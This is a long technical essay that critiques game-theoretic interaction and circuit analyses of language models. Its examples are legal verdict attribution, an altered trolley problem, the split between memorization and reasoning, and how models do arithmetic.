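The panel labelled "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" as relevant, "morning" and "had an argument" as irrelevant, and "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" as forbidden. In SaulLM, "slightly injured" had an AND effect of 0.47 and "bit" had one of 0.33, and an OR interaction between the two added 0.10. But the strongest effects Chen and colleagues report came from forbidden phrases in Bob's part of the story, with −1.04 for "death" and 0.93 for "with a shovel". "Injuring", also forbidden, had an effect of 0.19. The reliable share was 41.5%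 in SaulLM and 44.5% in BAI-Law, where "death" had an effect of −0.43.

Chen and colleagues infer that SaulLM tends to memorize sensitive words, such as weapons, together with verdicts, and doesn't work out who did what.

### What an even spread would score

Only four of the ten phrases are relevant, so a share of 41.5% is less bad than it sounds. If a model's effects were spread evenly over single phrases, regardless of who did what, the share would be 40%. AND effects spread evenly over pairs would give about 31%, because 14 of the 45 pairs contain a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For groups of three, the share would be only 17%. OR effects would give 40% at every order, because of the equal split.

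The same calculation is possible for two other cases. In the first, Andy punches Bob in a fight and Bob falls into a coma. The irrelevant phrases in this case mostly describe feelings. In the second, two men rob a judge.

| Case | Relevant, irrelevant, forbidden | Even over single phrases | Even over AND pairs | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy and Bob | 4, 2, 4 | 40% | 31% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
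| Punch | 4, 6, 0 | 40% | 67% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Robbery | 3, 7, 0 | 30% | 53% | 81.4% | 78.9% |

In the punch and robbery cases, both models put far more weight on the relevant phrases than an even spread over single phrases would, but in the case of Andy and Bob they put barely more. SaulLM's 41.5% therefore shows that the sizes of its effects barely separate Andy's acts from everything else, not that the model favoured the wrong facts. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the models respond to violent facts regardless of who was responsible, though it comes from a single case.

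It also means that 50% is not a natural threshold for the five datasets. If a typical case has four relevant phrases out of ten, effects spread evenly over single phrases would already be "over half" unsound. A fairer test would keep each case's measured effects and shuffle the labels. In the case of Andy and Bob, there are 3,150 ways to assign four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden labels. If the real labels gave a lower unsound share than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model would be favouring the relevant facts. This test would also account for the orders of the model's interactions.

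The reliable share also depends on the fit. Suppose the model's score is 1 if "bit" or "hit" is present and 0 otherwise. The reliable share is 50% if the fit uses one OR interaction, but 33% if it uses three AND interactions (1 for "bit", 1 for "hit" and −1 for the pair), although the model's outputs are the same. Repeated fits to the same sentence can return very different lists of interactions, so a single fit is a weak basis for comparing 41.5% with 44.5%.

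The cutoff for large interactions could matter too. For SaulLM in the punch case, Chen and colleagues report an average strength of 0.078 for the top 50 interactions and 0.005 for the other 1,998, which gives totals of about 3.9 and about 10. Most of the small effects may be noise that cancels out, but a measure that adds up absolute values can change a lot when the cutoff excludes over two thirds of the total.

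### When another person's act is evidence

The reliable share counts every effect of a forbidden phrase as an error, whether it raises or lowers the score. Suppose one model confuses the two men, adding 1 to the assault score for each of Andy's four phrases and each of Bob's. A second model adds 1 for each of Andy's phrases and subtracts 1 for each of Bob's. Both models have a reliable share of 50%.

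The −1.04 for "death" is probably not a mistake. It measures how the model's output differs between the text with only "death" visible and the text with all ten phrases masked, apart from whatever the fit assigns to OR interactions. With only "death" visible, the text mentions two defendants and a dead man but not what either defendant did to him. That makes homicide more likely and assault less likely, and a lawyer reading the same fragment would presumably agree.

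This is a problem only if the model fails to correct for it once the text shows that Bob struck the fatal blow. Suppose "death" lowers the score for assault by 1, "hit" and "death" together raise it by 1, and Andy's acts add 1. In the full text, Bob's acts then have no net effect on Andy's verdict, which is correct. But the correction contains forbidden phrases, so it counts as unreliable too, and the reliable share is 33%. Chen and colleagues suggest giving extra weight in training to cases with correct verdicts and a low reliable share, and adding that share to the reward in reinforcement learning. With this definition of reliability, such training could penalize a model for keeping track of who did what.

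SaulLM's effects don't look like such a correction, though. The largest positive effect involving Bob's phrases is the 0.93 for the shovel alone. The three effects for "death", "with a shovel" and "injuring" nearly cancel, adding up to only 0.08, but this may be due to chance. If Bob hit Charlie with the shovel and Charlie survived, the −1.04 would disappear and the shovel might still count towards Andy's assault. The shovel is therefore better evidence of a flaw than "death". This evidence is still open to some debate, since courts can hold people who attack someone together responsible for each other's acts, and three of the 16 annotators labelled "hit" as relevant to Andy.

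Some of the labels are questionable as well. In one fraud case, Andy tricks Bob out of money "by falsely promising to" help him get a bank loan. The panel labelled that phrase irrelevant, so its effect of 0.84 in SaulLM counts as unreliable, but it labelled "falsely claimed" relevant in another fraud case. Lying is central to fraud, and relabelling the false promise as relevant would raise the first case's reliable share from only about 30 to 33%.

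### Cancellation

Chen and colleagues also measure how much positive and negative interactions cancel out. They sum the signed effects of the AND interactions and take the absolute value, then do the same for the OR interactions. They add the two results, divide by the total strength, and subtract this ratio from 1. If all effects have the same sign, cancellation is 0%.

The values were between 63% and 98% for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 30% for SaulLM on one English dataset. Chen and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign of "inherent ambiguity" in the models' judgments.

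But cancellation is normal in AND interactions, even when nothing is ambiguous. It is 75% for the AND interactions of "never fails" (−1, −2 and 5), although the classifier handles the negation correctly, and 80% for the majority vote among three documents. High cancellation is a reason to look closer at particular effects, such as the shovel's, but it isn't enough to distinguish confusion from an exception or a correction.

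### Low orders and long chains of reasoning

Chen and colleagues chart four combinations of model and dataset, and in all four, interactions among few phrases dominated. They write that this challenges the assumption that LLMs can do long-chain reasoning, and they compare the models to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

The experiment can't support that claim, because the models had no opportunity to write any reasoning. The prompt ends just before the charge, and the value function scores the tokens of the charge. The DeepSeek model comes from a line that normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but the prompt skips that stage. The results therefore describe immediate verdicts. A study of longer reasoning would have to let the model write it and then measure how the verdict depends on the case and on the written steps.

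Order is the number of phrases that act together, so it is also a poor measure of how many steps a model takes. A model could go through many steps starting from a single phrase, and a simple rule that checks whether more than half of the phrases are present can produce high-order interactions.

The researchers deliberately chose simple cases, which favour low-order interactions, and many of the texts nearly contain the answer. In the case where the robbery victim was a lawyer, "robbed" alone had an effect of 1.59 on SaulLM's score for "Robbery", far more than any other interaction. Getting from "robbed" to "Robbery" doesn't require combining facts. A harder version could say that the men held a knife and took Andy's belongings, without naming the crime. If the knife and the taking still had only separate effects, the comparison with a bag of words would be more convincing.

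### The victim's occupation

In the robbery case, Andy is a judge who walks home late at night after "a day's work". Two men follow, hold a knife and rob Andy. SaulLM answered "Robbery". When the researchers replaced "a judge" with "a volunteer", it answered "Not mentioned". They attribute the change largely to interactions that involve the occupation, but the effects they report for other occupations don't fit this explanation:

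| Victim's occupation | Effect of the occupation alone | Effect with "a day's work" and "belongings" | SaulLM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.19 | 0.22 | Robbery |
| Policeman | 0.16 | 0.20 | Robbery |
| Lawyer | 0.13 | not listed | Robbery |
| Programmer | 0.20 | 0.22 | Not mentioned |
| Volunteer | not listed | 0.06 | Not mentioned |

"A programmer" supports "Robbery" about as much as "a judge" does, and more than "a lawyer" does, yet only in the programmer's case does the model stop answering "Robbery". One likely reason is that the value function scores only "Robbery", while the answer also depends on the score of "Not mentioned". Analyzing the difference between the two scores would be better suited to explaining the change.

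The best evidence is the occupation swap itself, which doesn't rely on interactions. A victim's occupation should not affect whether the crime is robbery, but changing it changed SaulLM's answer. It is less clear whether this is prejudice. The answer "Not mentioned" reads more like a remark that the text doesn't state a charge than an acquittal, and if the two answers were almost tied, any small change of wording might have had the same effect. The occupations that kept the verdict all relate to the law, which is suggestive, but the researchers tried only five occupations in one short case.

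BAI-Law answered "Robbery" for all five, although the effect of the occupation alone ranged from 0.29 for a judge to 0.11 for a policeman. In a theft case, SaulLM answered "Larceny" when the defendant was a lawyer and "Theft" when the defendant was a programmer, which are nearly the same verdict. Here too, the change shows that the occupation affects the output, but not that the model treats one group worse.

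### Swapping facts in many cases

To confirm that a model confuses defendants, one could swap the names in many cases like Andy and Bob's. If Andy now wields the shovel, his verdict should change to a form of homicide. One could also vary only what Bob did, which should not change Andy's verdict. If the reliable share is a good measure, models should fail these tests more often on cases where the share is low. Chen and colleagues analyzed only cases that the models judged correctly, so we can't tell from their results whether a low share predicts mistakes.

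Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment of this kind on personal details, without using interactions. In *LLMs on Trial*, they took 1,100 Chinese court documents and replaced one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of facts, which they gave to 16 models. They left out cases where the fact could be legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

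They distinguish inconsistency, which is how often the output changes when the fact changes, from bias, which is a change in a consistent direction. They measured bias with a regression on the logarithm of the prison sentence in months, using a separate constant for each document so that the regression compares versions of the same case. By these definitions, SaulLM's switch from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned" is one instance of inconsistency, and calling it bias would require a pattern over many cases.

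Hu and colleagues found both problems across the models, and the bias was stronger for demographic facts than for others. More accurate predictions were associated with more bias. This may be because human judges' sentences contain some of the same bias, which a model reproduces when it imitates them well. Model size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference.

This is much better evidence than a single swapped occupation that irrelevant personal facts affect LLMs' legal decisions. But it concerns the length of sentences, so it doesn't confirm that occupations change the charge or that models blame one defendant for another's acts. The inconsistency figures also need a baseline. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, LLMs can give different answers to identical prompts even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

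One can also audit a correct answer by checking which law the model cites. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested four LLMs on 238 questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a known governing provision. The prompts didn't ask for citations, but the models often gave them. In criminal law, between 24.0 and 42.4% of valid responses had the right answer without the right provision. A missing citation doesn't prove that the answer had a bad basis, and a model may cite the correct provision without having relied on it. To find out whether the answer depended on the right rule, one would have to change the fact that determines whether the provision applies and check whether the answer changes too.

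## An altered trolley problem: recall or attention to the prompt

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment in ethics, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it, usually at the cost of one other life. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version without the dilemma, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people tied to the track. The bystander can still change its direction with a lever, but hasn't stretched and might strain something. The prompt ends with "True or False: You should not pull the lever." The right answer is "True", but the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

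The model may have recalled the famous problem and answered that instead of the altered one. As with the legal verdicts, interactions can show which words the answer depends on. This case also had a follow-up test with rewritten prompts.

The 2025 study measured the error rate on one fairly old model, the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. The instructions allowed the model to answer only True or False, so it couldn't work through the puzzle in writing first.

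Newer models seem to do better on altered puzzles, but the evidence is limited. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), published on a personal website, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with two from Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, using 94 short prompts that included modified riddles. The models' results still differed on only a "handful" of the prompts. This suggests that most of the riddles are now easy, although the results would also match on riddles that every model fails.

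*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the altered version, the contestant should not switch, but several models still answered "switch".

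### What SHAP and SPEX found

Kang and colleagues used the words of the puzzle as units and replaced masked words with an "unknown" token. They never masked the final question. The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". If the probabilities of these two answers sum to 1, an error rate of 92.1% corresponds to a value of about −2.5.

According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" counted most strongly against the right answer, while the last sentence, about the strain, seemed to help. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues call this combination emblematic of the original problem and suggest that the model may be overfit to it.

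SHAP could easily miss such an effect. Under their conversion formulas, a Fourier coefficient for an even number of words adds nothing to any word's Shapley value, because the parity of an even set is the same whether all its words are present or all are masked, which leaves no difference to divide among them. An AND interaction among four words would add a quarter of its value to each word's score, but the four scores wouldn't show that the words act together.

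The negative interaction isn't a mistake in itself, though. The puzzle is harmless because of the word "away", but a Fourier coefficient averages over all masks, half of which hide that word, and an AND interaction of the four words uses only prompts that hide it. Someone who reads about a trolley, five people on a track and a lever, but not which way the trolley is going, would probably also assume the usual problem and answer "False". The model's mistake is that it doesn't change its answer enough when "away" is visible. Interactions that include "away" would be more informative, because a model that takes the direction into account should have strongly positive ones.

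### The synonym test

In 2026 Butler and colleagues reported that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

This is good evidence that the error depends on the wording, because the facts stay the same and the rewritten prompts are ordinary text with no gaps. It also makes some other explanations less likely. For example, a model that failed because of the "not" in the question should also fail on the synonyms.

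The test doesn't isolate an effect of order four, because replacing all four words also removes every effect of the single words, pairs and trios among them. The table compares four ways the words might work. It uses made-up values of −2.4 for the original prompt and 4 for the prompt with four synonyms, which correspond to failure rates of 92% and 2%.

| What lowers the score | Original | Both "trolley"s replaced | "Pulling" and "lever" replaced | All four replaced | Effect of order four |
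|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately, by 1.6 | 92% | 31% | 31% | 2% | 0 |
| "Pulling" and "lever" separately, by 3.2 each | 92% | 92% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Only all four words together | 92% | 2% | 2% | 2% | −6.4 |
| Any one of the four words | 92% | 92% | 92% | 2% | 6.4 |

The reported results fit the second and fourth rows, neither of which has a negative effect of order four. The third row, the pure AND effect, fits badly because if the error needed all four words, replacing "trolley" alone should have fixed it.

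This doesn't refute the SPEX result. These patterns can mix, and a synonym is a different reference state from an "unknown" token. "Tram" may still trigger recall of the trolley problem, while a gap may not. But the synonym test supports a broader finding than SPEX reported: some of these words, in some combination, lead the model to the wrong answer.

### Sixteen prompts

To measure the effect of order four, one would write a prompt for every combination of original words and synonyms. With four words that makes 2⁴ = 16 prompts. Let V₀ be the value for the prompt with no original words, V₁ the sum of the values for the four prompts with one original word, and so on up to V₄. The effect of order four is

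$$I=V_4-V_3+V_2-V_1+V_0$$

This is the AND formula with synonyms as the reference state. The same 16 values also give the effects of the four single words, the six pairs and the four trios. Butler and colleagues report on at most a few of the 16 prompts, and the missing values could make the four-word effect positive, negative or zero.

The calculation should use log-probabilities, not failure rates. In the first row of the table, the four words act separately and the effect of order four is zero. The same calculation with failure rates gives −30 percentage points. This happens because a rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so equal steps in the score change it by unequal amounts.

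It seems best to change all forms of a word together. "Lever" occurs twice in the puzzle and again in the question, which also contains "pull". If "lever" becomes "handle" in the puzzle but not in the question, the model may fail because the text is confusing. The two occurrences of "trolley" are harder to handle, since half the prompts would contain both "trolley" and "tram" and might seem to describe two vehicles. Repeating the test with several sets of synonyms would show how much the results depend on the particular substitutes. Replacing four other words, such as "people" and "track", would show whether any unusual wording helps.

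The test would be much stronger if each prompt also had a second version in which the trolley is heading towards the five people. When the prompt uses synonyms, the model may answer "True" only because that is its default for an unfamiliar question. The altered puzzle mentions nobody else who could be hurt, so the right answer to the second version is "False". A model that takes the direction into account should answer the two versions differently.

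### Models available only through an interface

Outsiders can't look for a circuit behind GPT-4o mini's error, but they can run SPEX or the 16 prompts. SPEX needs far more calls. With the main settings of Kang and colleagues, it would need 27,648 for a puzzle of about 47 words. An analyst could therefore run SPEX on a cheap model to choose the words, then check them with the 16 prompts on an expensive one.

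The interface also has to return log-probabilities. If it returns only text, the analyst has to repeat each prompt and count the answers. Even with 100 repetitions of each of the 16 prompts, or 1,600 calls, the effect of order four would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the patterns in the table, which is large for an effect of 6.4.

### Splitting interactions into memory and reasoning

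Synonyms test recall indirectly, by making a prompt less familiar. Lou, Chen and colleagues tried to measure recall directly in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024), using the AND-OR interactions of Zhang's group. Their prompts pair a premise with a question, such as "Caren works as a teacher" followed by "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a". The value function is the log-odds of the expected next word. They treat the output without the premise as memory, and the change the premise causes as reasoning.

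They picked ten words in each question as units. They also wrote nine variants of each prompt that should have the same answer. Some add an irrelevant detail ("and she likes singing"), some paraphrase the premise and some change names. For each set of words S they compared three interactions: I_q(S) from the question alone, I(S) from the full prompt, and Ī(S) from outputs averaged over the prompt and its variants. These give three effects:

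- **Foundational memorization** is I_q(S), the interaction without the premise.
- **In-context reasoning** is Ī(S) − I_q(S), the average change when the premise is present.
- **Chaotic memorization** is I(S) − Ī(S), the part due to the wording of this particular prompt.

Suppose "Emily" and "works" have an interaction of 0.5 in the question alone, 1.2 on average with the premise, and 1.3 in the original prompt. The three effects are then 0.5, 0.7 (1.2 − 0.5) and 0.1 (1.3 − 1.2). They always add up to I(S), the interaction in the original prompt, because the other terms cancel, so the exact sum is not evidence that the effects are labeled correctly.

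Lou and colleagues also sort the reasoning effects by how they change the combined effect of the two kinds of memorization. A reasoning effect is "enhanced" if it has the same sign as that combined effect. If the signs differ, it is "reversed" when the reasoning effect is larger and "eliminated" otherwise, even if it removes only a little of the memorized effect.

They tested three models on ten handwritten prompts. The table gives each type's share of the total strength, with standard deviations.

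| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context reasoning | 39.12% ± 7.04 | 42.82% ± 3.30 | 45.24% ± 7.09 |
| Chaotic memorization | 7.37% ± 3.65 | 7.57% ± 2.73 | 7.81% ± 4.00 |
| Foundational memorization (the rest) | 53.51% | 49.61% | 46.95% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest reasoning share, but with ten prompts and this much spread, the ranking could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how its input was masked. Lou and colleagues describe masking a word by replacing its internal representation, which outsiders can't do in GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they don't mention another method.

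Their main finding is that the premise mostly weakened memorized interactions, especially those among many words, and strengthened or reversed a few interactions among small numbers of words. They interpret this as the model using the premise to filter out irrelevant memories. But any extra sentence might have a similar effect. They added irrelevant details only to prompts that already had the relevant premise, so a useful control would be to replace the premise with an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather.

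The reasoning share is also hard to interpret. If the premise exactly cancels a memorized effect of 2, the reasoning effect is −2 and the share is 50%, even though the interaction in the full prompt is zero. Shares around 40% could therefore come mostly from cancellation, and a higher share doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

Unstable fits could also inflate the reasoning share. The two equally good lists of rules for "never fails" describe identical outputs. If one list came from the question alone and the other from the prompts with the premise, the reasoning share would be 40%, even though the premise had changed nothing. The real fits were probably steadier, because chaotic memorization is also a difference between two fits, and its share was below 8%.

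### What counts as memory

The labels are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. In one prompt, the premise is that David has a month of vacation. The question says that it starts at the beginning of June and ends at the beginning of a month that the model must name. Without the premise, a model can still guess "July" because the question mentions June. Lou and colleagues would count this as memorization, although the guess depends on a fact in the prompt.

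The opposite mistake, counting word association as reasoning, is also possible. Another prompt introduces Peter, a pianist, and his apprentice Emily, and ends with "Emily plays the". The premise could make "piano" more likely just because "pianist" is a related word, without any inference from the apprenticeship. To check, one could change the prompt to say that Emily has never met Peter. If "piano" still became just as likely, the model would be relying on the association.

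Lou and colleagues found that 76% of the interaction between "Emily" and "plays" was foundational memorization, and concluded that the model wrongly associates these words with the piano. They used a different test for Emily, replacing her name with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, and the model answered "violin". This shows that a well-known name can outweigh the premise, but the new name has its own association with the violin, so the result provides little evidence about what the model had learned about "Emily".

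The example also shows a problem with the definitions, which make the split between memorization and reasoning depend on which variants the researchers happen to write. Lou and colleagues treat prompts that differ only in names as logically equivalent, so by their own rule the effect of "Joshua Bell" is chaotic memorization. If they had included famous musicians among the variants, the average would have changed, and so would the reasoning share.

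Lou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between memory and reasoning, because a model also has to memorize the rules it reasons with. In its 2026 study of legal judgments, the group instead asks lawyers and volunteers which phrases should matter. This avoids having to define memory, but it can't show where a model learned to use a phrase.

### Wording, facts and recall

Both methods can measure what a model's answer depends on. The synonym test keeps the facts and changes the wording, while Lou and colleagues keep the question and add or remove a premise. The two ideas combine well for the trolley puzzle, which could be posed in familiar or unfamiliar wording, with the trolley heading away from or towards the people. If GPT-4o mini answered "False" to both directions in the familiar wording, but answered both correctly with synonyms, we would know that it can use the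 direction and that the familiar wording interferes.

This would still not prove that the model recalls the original problem when it fails, or that it reasons when it succeeds. Over-fitting happens during training, and the prompts don't show what the model was trained on. Unfamiliar wording doesn't rule out recall either. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, some of the stronger models recognized the source of a reworded problem. A model could recognize the trolley problem behind the synonyms, notice that the direction has changed, and use both its memory and the facts in the prompt to answer correctly.

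## Arithmetic: interactions compared with circuits

Researchers couldn't tell from prompts alone whether GPT-4o mini recalled the trolley problem, and outsiders can't inspect its internals. Arithmetic on open models is easier to study because researchers can inspect the models and every problem has one right answer. The models can solve many problems without writing out steps, and researchers have used both interactions and circuits to explain how.

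### The interaction study

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sorted interactions by the kinds of words in them. In a question such as "What is 3 plus 5?", the operands are 3 and 5, the operator is "plus", and the rest is background. Operand interactions are among numbers, operator interactions are among operators, operand-operator interactions combine the two, and background interactions involve the remaining words.

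In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Wen (2025) describes tests on seven LLMs with handwritten problems. Six templates have one operator and two numbers, and 29 have two operators and three numbers. The value function compares internal states instead of scoring the answer:

$$v_l(T)=\cos\big(f_l(T),\,f_l(N)\big)$$

Here f_l(T) is the state of layer l when the model reads only the units in T, and f_l(N) is the state for the full prompt. Each state is a long list of numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The AND formula then gives the interactions at each layer. To compare types, the study averages the strength of each type's interactions and divides by a normalization term. It does the same for each order.

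On one-operator problems, Wen and colleagues identified operand-operator and high-order interactions as important, and found that models that were weak at these problems focused more on background interactions. On two-operator problems, they singled out operator and operand interactions. They call the ability to encode these interactions the "internal mechanism" by which LLMs solve the problems.

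The first result would be hard to avoid if v scored the answer, because nobody can work out 8 from "3 plus 5" with any of the three words missing. If v is 1 when the answer can be worked out and 0 otherwise, the only nonzero AND interaction is the one among all three words, which is both operand-operator and high-order. Both a model that had stored every sum in a table and one that added digit by digit would have this interaction.

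The background result is more informative, because the task doesn't require a model to depend on words like "What is". It also fits a 2024 study of attention heads, *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, which found that the heads that matter most for arithmetic focus on numbers and operators and are relatively insensitive to other words. But a comparison of seven models can't show that attention to the background causes the errors, since weak models probably differ from strong ones in many other ways.

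The two-operator result needs a more careful reading because the AND interaction between two operators compares prompts in which every number is masked. In "3 plus 5 times 2", "plus" and "times" then have no numbers to operate on. The interaction may reflect how the model represents the form of the expression, which matters because the multiplication has to come first, but it can't reflect the multiplication of 5 by 2. Interactions between operands have the opposite limitation because they come from prompts without an operator.

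Wen and colleagues also followed the interactions while a model trained on arithmetic problems, and used them to explain why LoRA is task-specific. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A change in interactions after such training is hard to interpret because training also changes the state for the full prompt, so the scores before and after compare masked prompts with two different targets. An extra check would be to train on addition alone and see whether accuracy and interactions change together on multiplication.

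### Two programs with the same interactions

Even a score for the answer would not show which steps produced it, as with the two programs for "never fails". Another example is XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two units, a and b, is present. The forum post *attributing to interactions with gcpd and gwpd* uses XOR as a basic example of an interaction, because whether changing b raises or lowers the output depends on a.

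One program computes the exclusive or of two bits, a and b, with logic gates. It works out "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another program computes the same function with ordinary arithmetic, as a + b − 2ab.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | Output of the gates | a + b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
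| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs match on every row, so both programs have AND interactions of 1 for a, 1 for b and −2 for the pair. These are the coefficients in a + b − 2ab, which the second program computes, but they don't show which program produced the outputs, since the gates give the same numbers. The Fourier coefficients, 0.5 for the empty set and −0.5 for the pair, resemble a third program, which writes each present unit as −1 and each masked unit as 1, multiplies the two, subtracts the product from 1 and halves the result. Which program the coefficients resemble depends on the formula the analyst chose.

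An analyst who could read the right intermediate value could tell the programs apart, because the interaction between a and b is −1 in "a or b" and 0 in a + b.

A cosine between whole states is a less precise measure. Suppose a layer's state consists of a constant 1 and two other numbers. The table gives the cosine with the full state for three possible layers (the last column was calculated from unrounded values).

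| The two other numbers | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a and b | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | −0.06 |
| "a or b" and "a and b" | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | −0.06 |
| a + b and ab | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.32 |

The arithmetic program has distinctive scores, but a layer that has computed both gates gets exactly the same scores as a layer that has only copied its inputs, so these interactions can't show whether any computation has happened yet. The cosine also gives the copying layer an interaction of −0.06, even though that layer doesn't combine a and b.

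The value for the full prompt comes from comparing a state with itself, so it is 1 at every layer, whether the model answers "3 plus 5" with 8 or 9. Layer-by-layer interactions can show at what depth the state starts to depend on the numbers and operator together, which an analysis of the final output can't do. They don't show whether that state contains the answer or whether later layers use it.

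An intervention can distinguish the two programs. When both units are present, setting "a and b" to 0 makes the first program output 1, while setting ab to 0 makes the second output 2. Circuit researchers make similar interventions on real models.

### The bag of heuristics

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, intervened on a model's activations to find which components matter for arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, built on this and asked what those components compute. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and used only prompts the model completed correctly to search for the circuit.

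They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If 158 then becomes less likely, or 38 more likely, the component matters. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information from a number or the operator to the last position. The middle and late MLP layers, which process each position separately, then raise the score of the right answer there.

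To check the circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over arithmetic prompts. The circuit alone kept 96% of the right answer's score, measured relative to the highest-scoring token. They call this measure faithfulness, but it differs from the R² that Kang and colleagues use, so the two can't be compared.

In these MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operator. Many respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If two hypothetical neurons also raised the scores of numbers that end in 8 and numbers from 140 to 160, only 158 would fit all three patterns and get the highest total, even though no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere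 between an algorithm and memorization.

The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to a heuristic, but the criterion was loose, since a neuron qualified if its pattern overlapped by more than 60% with one they had defined. Switching neurons off gave stronger evidence. When they switched off every neuron of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts that the rule applies to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. They also switched off neurons chosen for each prompt by the rules its numbers satisfy, which lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. Interaction analysis has no equivalent way to use an account of the model's internals to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

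The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. They expected fewer matching neurons for the incorrect ones but found more. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was only slightly lower on the incorrect prompts.

Other work has found similar rules with different tools. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are interpretable building blocks of the model's activations. A published review of the paper describes one feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. For 36 + 59, such a feature supplies the 5 in 95, and something else has to supply the 9. *Towards Understanding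 the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B into simpler heads and found that each arithmetic head fetches numbers by a set of unrelated heuristics. Heuristics appear whether a model is divided into neurons, features or heads, so they are probably not an artefact of any one of these divisions.

A network trained only on arithmetic can learn something closer to a textbook method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model reused the addition circuits for both operations.

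### Limits of the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and they warn that models which read single digits might work differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found a heuristic that doesn't depend on how a model splits numbers or on its size. A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, before it has worked out the carries from the right, and the LLMs in the study seem to look only one digit ahead. In 445 + 357, the tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the ones do. A model that looks no further than the tens has to guess whether the answer starts with 7 or 8. With more than two numbers the carries can be larger, so the model has to guess more often, and the LLMs did fail on sums of several numbers.

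Behavioural tests can also provide evidence that a model does not use a general algorithm. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 LLMs on sums of two whole numbers up to 2⁶⁴. They checked whether each model gave the same answer to A + B and B + A, and whether it could still add when symbols replaced digits, for example Y for 7. The models added ordinary numbers accurately but failed both checks. Column addition gives the same result in either order, while a set of partial rules might not. These tests need no access to the weights, and they compare prompts that an interaction analysis of a single sum would not include.

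These models are all old or small by current standards, and most of the experiments test immediate answers. A model that writes out its working could use quite different steps.

### Partial results and when the answer forms

To solve 3 + 5 × 2, a person first multiplies 5 by 2 to get 10, then adds 3 to get 13. A language model may also work out one part first. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) found intermediate results in the internal state of Llama 3.2-3B, especially after MLP blocks. *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, 2025) reports partial sums in problems with three numbers.

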